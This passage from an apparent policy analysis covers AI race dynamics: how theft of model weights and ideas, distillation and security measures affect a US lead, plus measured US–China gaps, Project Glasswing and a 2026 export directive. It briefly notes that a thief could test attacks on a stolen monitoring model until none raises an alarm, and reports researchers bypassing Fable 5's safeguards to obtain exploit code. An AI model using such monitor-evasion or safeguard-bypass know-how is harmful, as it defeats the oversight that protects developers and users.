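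Two further findings suggest that full theft of ideas would be worth less than the table implies. The first is that some methods become more valuable as training runs grow. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little, or even do harm, in small runs but help more in larger ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites measurements showing that the transformer was six times as efficient as the design it replaced at about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as efficient at about 10¹⁷. If the gain rises smoothly between those points, a rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power would get an 18-fold improvement when the leader got a 28-fold one. The smaller gain is a real handicap, but the rival would still badly want the idea.

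The second finding comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, in different combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. A thief who took only the design would have missed about two-thirds of the improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the same were true of a leading developer's algorithms, stealing the design alone would raise r from 0.62 to only 0.68. Patel and Han studied only small models and their main training, so the proportions may differ for the largest models. A thief could also steal the data, or the methods for selecting it.

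### More chips, new ideas and AI researchers

A rival that steals every idea can stop the lead from growing if its computing power contributes as much to its progress as the leader's does. The rival can reduce the lead only by adding something the leader lacks.

| What the rival has | r | Monthly change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Its own work only | 0.62 | +0.38 |
| All the leader's ideas | 0.80 | +0.20 |
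| The leader's pace in computing power, without theft | 0.82 | +0.18 |
| All the leader's ideas and its pace in computing power | 1.00 | 0 |
| All the leader's ideas, plus new ideas worth half its earlier research | 1.01 | −0.01 |

In this example, expanding computing power as fast as the leader does helps the rival slightly more than stealing all the leader's ideas, but it only keeps the hardware gap from widening. To catch up in total computing power, the rival would have to expand faster than the leader for a while, and the lead could shrink during that time.

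The last row assumes that half of the rival's own research produces ideas the leader doesn't have, and that the leader doesn't learn them. If the rival published those ideas, the leader would benefit equally. The row also assumes that relying on stolen work doesn't weaken the rival's own research, as it did East Germany's.

Anthropic has argued that stopping distillation and the evasion of chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The calculation without theft gives a lead within that range, 15.1 months after two years, but this result depends on setting the rival's pace at 0.62. At a pace of 0.9, the lead would grow from six months to only 8.4 in the same time, even without theft.

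Stealing a model that can do AI research has a different effect because it speeds up the rival's own work. Suppose the leader builds an AI that doubles the pace of its algorithmic progress. The leader's total pace rises from 1 to 1.6, and a rival without such an AI falls from 0.62 of the leader's pace to 0.39. If the rival steals the AI and its algorithmic progress also doubles, it recovers to 0.65, slightly above its original 0.62. If the leader's next AI triples the pace of algorithmic progress, the rival falls to 0.47 until it steals that AI too.

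The rival also needs chips to run the stolen AI. If a chip shortage means that the AI speeds up the rival's research by 50% instead of doubling its speed, r recovers only to 0.52. So a lack of chips could limit what the rival gains from the theft as well as the size of the models it can train.

How much AI speeds up research is disputed. In April 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive but sped up overall progress by only 15 to 20 per cent. Engineering is only part of the work, and researchers still have to wait for experiments to run. By November, METR had found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

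AI assistance may not be the main cause of that doubling. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, that OpenAI's progress had also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were still weak and the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, which let it catch up. nostalgebraist suggests the simplest explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

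If AI assistance caused the speed-up, a stolen model could help a rival's researchers a great deal. If one family of training techniques caused it, stealing those techniques early could have helped just as much. In that case, the episode also shows how a developer can close a gap without theft, by adopting a method that is publicly known to exist.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of theft during an AI race is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which is based on forecasts, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In it, an American company called OpenBrain leads its Chinese rival, DeepCent, by about six months in mid-2026. OpenBrain's model, Agent-1, speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. If China stole the model's weights, its own research could speed up by nearly as much.

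In AI 2027, Chinese leaders think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They have to decide whether to take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model. In the first calculation above, a theft at month 0 saves the rival three months, while a theft at month 12 saves 6.6, because the lead has grown. Judged by the lead at the end of the second year, waiting is better unless it cuts the chance of success by more than about 55 per cent. But a model that speeds up research starts helping the rival as soon as it is stolen, which favours stealing early.

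In the scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which by then can triple the pace of algorithmic progress. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over a mixture of chips that are hard to use together. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent takes about a month to get them running almost as efficiently as the Americans' chips, and Agent-2 does much of that work. But in March, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, which makes its algorithmic progress four times as fast as it would be without AI.

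With the 60/40 split and the rival's paces from earlier, DeepCent would move at 0.52 times OpenBrain's pace with Agent-2 and 0.22 times without it. The theft would more than double DeepCent's relative speed, but OpenBrain's lead would still grow. This generously assumes that DeepCent gets the full benefit of Agent-2 with half the chips.

The scenario's events follow from its assumptions, so they are not evidence that theft would work out this way. One of those assumptions is already out of date. *AI 2027* has a single dominant American company, but at the start of 2026 its writers observed that several were competing for first place. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind.

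A thief has more targets when more companies are near the front. If three developers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of losing their weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose them would be 66 per cent. If the stolen model came from a company one month behind the leader, a thief with a three-month delay would end up four months behind the leader, compared with three if it had stolen the leader's own model. The leader's lead over a foreign rival therefore depends partly on how well its domestic competitors protect their models.

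### Does one theft make the next easier?

A stolen model can help the thief break into other networks, including the developer's. The thief can run it without the safeguards and account bans that a customer would face. If the developer uses the same model to watch for intruders, the thief can also test attacks on the stolen copy until one raises no alarm.

Theft reduces the leader's advantage in hacking skill but doesn't remove it. If thefts happen yearly, the rival's best model is three months behind the leader's just after a theft and 6.6 months behind just before the next. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leader's model could handle tasks 1.6 times as long as the rival's just after a theft and 2.6 times as long just before the next.

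Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models to find vulnerabilities before others find them with weaker ones. Even if rivals' models were equally good, a leader with more chips could run more copies of its own. But the leader benefits only if it uses its newest model for defence and fixes the vulnerabilities the model finds.

A discovered theft may make the next one harder. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network traffic detects a theft when it notices an unusual transfer. The government then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the company closes most of its outside connections. It keeps some fast links between data centres because cutting them would slow training.

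Suppose a thief makes one attempt a year, with a 30 per cent chance of success. If each success raises the next year's chance to 45 per cent, the thief succeeds in about 35 per cent of years in the long run. If each success instead alerts the developer and lowers the next year's chance to 15 per cent, the thief succeeds in 26 per cent of years. Neither change is large, because most attempts follow a failure. One success strongly affects later attempts only if the advantage from it lasts for years or the thief can stay inside the network.

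### What players do when they are losing

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act out an AI race as governments and technology companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Teams often reached the most powerful kind of AI at the same time, so those games had several winners.

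The shared finishes fit the idea that theft narrows leads, but they don't show that theft caused them. Players also competed for researchers, data and computing power, and sometimes made agreements. The findings come from the recollections of the three people who ran the games. The rules determined how easy stealing was, so the games are better evidence of what people would try than of how well it would work.

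A narrower lead did not necessarily make the race calmer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams often split into national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. In *AI 2027*, the American president responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because the company has already cut its main site off from outside networks. The United States and China then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

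A rival that steals from the frontrunner also learns how far behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI race in which each team chooses how careful to be, and more care slows it down. In the model, the danger grew as teams learned more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close has more reason to be less careful.

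Developers sometimes reveal their position deliberately. In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict text, to help the industry agree on safety limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as accepting that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic responded by publishing its own figures. If a rival spied instead, only the rival would get that picture, and the leader might go on planning as if its position were still secret.

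## How large is the lead now, and is it shrinking?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese and open-weight models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. In May 2024 the Chinese lag was 14 months. It is less clear whether the gap has kept narrowing since 2025, because the measures conflict.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index and uses it to measure the gap between American and Chinese models. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts the time since the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. A 14-month gap separated GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, from the first Chinese model to pass it. The smallest gap up to the end of 2025 was four months, and the average was seven.

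For open-weight models, Epoch AI uses a more lenient rule. It recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. By this rule, open models were three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind from January to May 2026. If the open model had to score higher outright, the 2026 gap would be six months.

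The two gaps differ, at seven months and three, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules used to measure each gap. Some of it comes from Meta, an American company whose Llama models were among the best open-weight models in the earlier years.

American companies are much closer to one another. The table shows the best score of several leading companies in Epoch AI's May 2026 data.

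| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159 | 156–167 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 157 | 154–165 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156 | 153–164 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155 | 151–164 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 152 | 148–159 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 20 April | 150 | 147–159 |
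| Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 150 | 148–157 |

Between November 2025 and March 2026, the top score passed from Google to OpenAI, back to Google, and then to OpenAI again. By the rule Epoch AI uses for countries, Claude Opus 4.7 was about six weeks behind the leader when Anthropic released it, while Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. The ranges around the scores overlap so much that the order of the American companies is uncertain.

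### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, compares them using a method from school testing, with each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks for the older American model whose ability is closest to the Chinese model's.

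In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and scored it at 800 points, against 1,260 for GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 per cent chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 that June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking. The overall gap therefore seems to have shrunk from eight months to six. But the results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 46 per cent to 79 per cent. The two Chinese models' scores were too close to separate on most of the tests they both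 took. The clearest improvement was on a set of hacking challenges, of which GLM-5.2 solved 39 per cent and DeepSeek's model an estimated 32 per cent.

Britain's AISI compares open and closed models on hacking alone in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The tests were 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks such as The Last Ones. The open model GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on the short tasks, but on the networks it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

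Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that in October 2026 the best open model on its index of hacking skill, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models. In September, open models had trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

| Measured by | What is compared | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|---|
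| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 14 months (May 2024) | 5 months (April 2026, from Epoch AI's scores for Kimi K2.6) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months (average, January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (average, January to May 2026) |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, general ability | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) |
| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months (January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (June 2026) |
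| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, hacking | – | 6 to 7 months (October 2026) |

Only figures in the same row are safe to compare. The last two rows come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap in hacking widened again during the summer. AISI also warned in July that its result didn't show whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

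The same lead in months can also give a larger advantage when progress speeds up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 8 months. At that rate, a six-month lead means the leader's models can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as its rival's can. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, they can handle tasks 2.4 times as long.

### The test of Kimi K3

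Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American institutes published a week later, found K3 to be the strongest open-weight model so far at hacking, but well below the best American models.

One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The model tries to exploit each flaw and earns credit for every stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, the previous best open model, scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage on any of the 41 targets, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of them on average.

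On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. The average step is more informative because it uses every run, including the failures.

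The institutes call their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone and is less precise than their estimates for other models. The Last Ones had the same limits as in AISI's earlier tests, such as the lack of defenders, and its designers had built in a route through it. The institutes also tested the American models without the outer safeguards that the public versions have. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary criminal than it was in the tests.

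Even this one assessment doesn't give a single figure for the lag. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April and Kimi K3 in July, which suggests a lag of three months. At running code through V8, Kimi K3 had not yet matched the best closed models, so nobody could say how long catching up would take.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. The assessment is consistent with his estimate, since Kimi K3 failed to run code on any of the 41 targets. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats Kimi K3 as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink, because it came ten weeks after Amodei's estimate and rivalled American models on key benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly measure abilities other than hacking.

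By the end of 2026, the July result was out of date because Moonshot's next model had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on better-defended networks.

### Why the gap is hard to read

Several widely quoted figures make the lead look almost gone. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the two countries' top models has "closed almost completely".

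Percentages like these depend heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on three mathematics tests and one science test was 3 per cent below GPT-5.5's. Both models answered nearly everything correctly on those tests, so there was little room for a difference. DeepSeek's average was 46 per cent lower than GPT-5.5's on the hacking, abstract-reasoning and code-translation tests.

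Developers also tune their models to well-known tests. DeepSeek's published results made V4 Pro look about two months behind, rather than eight. CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it didn't pick the ones on which the model did badly, and developers couldn't have trained on two of the tests. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private code-translation test. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Epoch AI thinks such tuning probably makes its own index understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests.

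Public comparisons also miss the part of the lead that comes from unreleased models. Epoch AI's index includes only models with enough public results, and American developers sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons. Chinese developers may also have better models than they release, but outsiders can't compare the two sides' unreleased models.

Computing budgets matter because many models do better when they can work for longer. Testers usually set the same limit on how much text each model can process, but the price of processing that text varies widely between models. AISI calculated that a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek's model 71 times, which would help if it occasionally succeeded but not if it got stuck at the same step every time.

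Finally, small changes in scores can shift the estimates by months. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI's index put DeepSeek-V3.2 about two points below OpenAI's o3. After more results came in, the difference was less than one point, which counts as a tie. Under Epoch AI's rule for countries, that revision cuts China's lag on the day DeepSeek-V3.2 was released from seven and a half months to less than four. The estimates also depend on release dates. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind in April 2026, and if no better Chinese model had followed, the lag would have grown to nearly seven months by mid-June, even with no new US models.

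SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, argues that the gap between open and closed models does not follow a single trend. It describes three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each, a leading developer finds something new and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. If that is right, the gap will appear to shrink when measured from the start of an era, and to grow when measured from the end of one era to the start of the next.

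### What moves the gap

A rival can catch up by reading published research, studying open-weight models, hiring people who know the leader's methods, doing its own research, distilling the leader's models or breaking into the leader's network. It can also buy training data. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

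In April 2026 Epoch AI examined how far some of these routes could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It doubts that poorer companies can simply out-invent richer ones, because testing ideas takes computing power and richer companies can pay more for talent. A junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

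Copying known ideas is a more promising way to catch up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, several companies released their own within months. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for OpenAI's model. Knowing that something can be done gives rivals a reason to work on it, even if they don't know how it was done. But leaders can also learn from the papers their rivals publish.

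Epoch AI thinks distillation may help more, because it favours the company behind. It guesses that distillation could make a poorer company's computing power go several times further, but probably not ten times. The evidence is patchy. In one experiment, distillation reduced the computing power needed several-fold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, which suggests that the benefit varies greatly by skill.

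Epoch AI did not include intrusion in its analysis, but it observed that MiniMax and Zhipu were still using much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. A company that already had the leader's results would need fewer experiments, so this is some evidence that neither had them in full. The evidence is weak because a company might steal some results and still run experiments on everything else.

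### Telling the causes apart

Test scores can't show whether a model's skill came from stolen code or from its makers' own work, because the scores may be the same either way. Other evidence could help.

| Route | What would point to it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Companies in many countries adopt a method soon after a paper describes it | Some may have been working on it already |
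| Open weights | A new model's design or weights closely match a published model's | Common designs look alike |
| Hiring | A method appears soon after somebody who knew it arrives | The new employee may also have brought files |
| Independent research | Dated records of experiments, including failures | Companies rarely show them to outsiders |
| Distillation | Account records, and improvement mainly in the skills that the questions covered | Text from the web also contains AI answers |
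| Intrusion | Traces in the leader's network, or unpublished code and its mistakes in the rival's system | An employee may have leaked the same material |

Timing is especially useful evidence of how a rival caught up. A rival can't distil a model before getting access to it, and Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method on release day might need three months for a training run. So a rival that matches the method within a few weeks probably started work before the release. It may have had the same idea, heard about it from somebody or stolen it. If its model also contained a detail that the leader had never released, independent discovery would be much less likely.

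OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation during 2026, which could serve as a natural experiment. If distillation had been driving Chinese progress, the companies that relied on it should now slow down, mostly in the skills they had been copying. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and links this to export controls and the state of Chinese chips as well as the crackdown on distillation. A wider gap in 2027 therefore wouldn't show which of these caused it. It would be more informative to compare Chinese companies that had distilled heavily with others that had similar chips but hadn't.

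Officials have claimed more than this kind of evidence can support. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November 2026 that much of China's "apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and the September advisory from American security agencies made a similar claim. But counts of exchanges can't show how far behind the companies would have been without those exchanges.

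A narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence of theft. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival has been stealing secrets, and expects the gap to narrow in 60 per cent of cases with theft and 50 per cent of cases without it. Seeing the gap narrow should raise their estimate only to 34 per cent, and seeing it stay the same or widen should lower it only to 26 per cent.

A steady gap is just as ambiguous. In the earlier calculation of theft's effect on the lead, a rival that moved at 70 per cent of the leader's pace and stole its weights every year stayed between 3 and 6.6 months behind. A rival that started five months behind, matched the leader's pace and stole nothing would stay five months behind. Both cases fit most of the 2026 measurements. Measuring the gap would distinguish them only if the thefts stopped, because the slower rival would then start to fall further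 behind.

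## What can a leader do to keep its lead, and at what cost?

A leader can guard its secrets more strictly, delay or restrict the release of its best models, rely on its government to limit foreign access, or try to deter thieves. Each option also has drawbacks for the leader, some of which can be measured in months of progress, as the lead is.

### Security that slows research

If stricter security slows a leader's research by 5 per cent, the leader loses 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 months of progress over two years. The security is worth having only if it reduces a rival's expected gain from theft by more than that. In the earlier example, one theft of model weights saved the rival three months, so the security would have to cut the chance of that theft by more than 40 percentage points.

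The table extends this to other thefts, using the earlier illustrative numbers and assuming that the security stops the theft completely.

| Theft prevented | Months of lead saved after two years | Largest slowdown worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| One theft of weights, with a 20% chance of success | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| One theft of weights, certain to succeed | 3 | 12.5% |
| Continuous theft of all research ideas | 4.3 | 18% |
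| A theft of weights every year | 6.6 | 27.5% |

Even burdensome security is worthwhile if repeated theft is likely. But a 5 per cent slowdown may be too much if theft is unlikely, or if the rival can get much the same benefit by distilling the leader's models or hiring its staff. Developers don't publish how much their security slows them down, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

It makes sense to start with measures that barely affect research, such as hardware limits on outgoing data, and to reserve more disruptive ones, such as compartmentalized information and isolated sites, for the secrets most worth stealing.

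Vetting staff may also set the leader back. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, but a rule against foreign nationals would still exclude many researchers. If the rule slowed a developer's algorithmic progress by a sixth, and algorithms accounted for 60 per cent of its overall progress, the developer would advance 10 per cent more slowly and lose 2.4 months over two years. Some of the excluded researchers might also join a rival.

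A company that tightens security alone can also lose its lead to another American developer. If it is one month ahead and slows down by 5 per cent, it loses first place after 20 months. This helps explain why Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend their strictest security for the whole industry and don't promise to adopt it alone. A legal requirement would spread the burden across American companies, but it would still slow all of them relative to foreign rivals.

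### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of putting it on general sale. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the makers of important software fix its flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

The partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In October, Anthropic reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That figure comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't show how many flaws they fixed.

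Repairs were slower in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source software. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, compares two versions of the ledger.

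| Open-source findings | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed 202. But even 421 was less than 2 per cent of the findings at the time. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those partners can change their code without waiting for a volunteer to do it, so they have probably gained the most from the programme.

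Many of the unfixed findings may also matter less than Claude's ratings suggest. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent, according to Garrity. By November, attackers were known to have used just two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck had traced to Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objects that Anthropic won't release enough detail for outsiders to check its data, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos Preview did lead on ExploitGym, but that measures skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

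The unpublished findings are themselves worth stealing. There were about 30,600 of them in November, and a thief who copied the list would get leads on unpatched flaws in software used worldwide.

Glasswing gave defenders only a short head start. About two weeks after it began, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which did as well on AISI's simulated network The Last Ones as Mythos Preview had in April. GPT-5.5's safeguards still hindered criminals, but those of the open-weight Kimi K3 did not. Kimi K3 first completed the network in July, about fourteen weeks after Glasswing began, though it was less reliable and much worse at attacking browsers. Mozilla could fix hundreds of flaws in fourteen weeks, but maintainers who already had a backlog needed longer.

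Restricting a model also makes it harder to distil, but the developer gives up revenue that could have paid for chips.

Early access also leaves out most defenders. For example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in. Anthropic now offers vetted security teams three levels of access. The Hacker News reports that in one test of 50 hacking tasks, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users of Claude Opus 5.5, 46 for teams at the lowest level and none for teams at the next level up. A small company that has never applied has the same access as any ordinary user, and such companies are often the least able to defend themselves without help.

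### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using either version, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff.

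Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it apologised to customers and called the order a misunderstanding.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that finding. But if the finding is right, the order did not deny foreigners any dangerous capability revealed in the Amazon report, because they could get the same help from other models.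 The government may have worried more about a later bypass, which could have exposed everything Mythos 5 can do.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had long advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology changes hands. The order instead treated such access as an export, even though Congress was still considering a bill to give the department that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

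On 26 June the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers worldwide got the model back the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government early access to important new models.

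Allies lost more than nineteen days of access to Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reports that Al Carns, a British MP, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been trying out the model when the US cut it off. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, but the first organisations to get it back were all American. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards, the Grenada Chronicle reports. More than 100 senior American and allied security experts asked the government to reverse the order.

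Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with American control of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made its civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although it had been allied with the United States for decades. They also cite the American limits on exporting strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because anyone could copy the software. A hosted model is easier to control than encryption software because its owner can switch it off, but that advantage disappears once a rival publishes the weights of a similar model.

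The day after the order, the Chinese developer Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers anywhere could download it. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the market's reply. Zhipu can't have built the model overnight, so the order could have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Their argument that foreign customers learned from the order to keep an alternative ready is more convincing. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warns that restrictions like this could limit the worldwide sales on which Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend. If lower sales meant that these companies bought fewer chips, the restrictions could reduce the American lead they were meant to protect.

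Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that American chip controls backfired, because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while the controls were in force. This evidence is weaker, since the gap might have narrowed faster if China had been free to buy the chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes a middle position. It predicts that rivals will get around any single control and recommends combining several, including limits on the computing power needed to train strong models and on access to finished models.

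In October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, which the American order did restrict. It exempts technology that is already public. Countries that turned to Chinese open-weight models after June could keep those they had downloaded, but they can't be sure of getting later ones.

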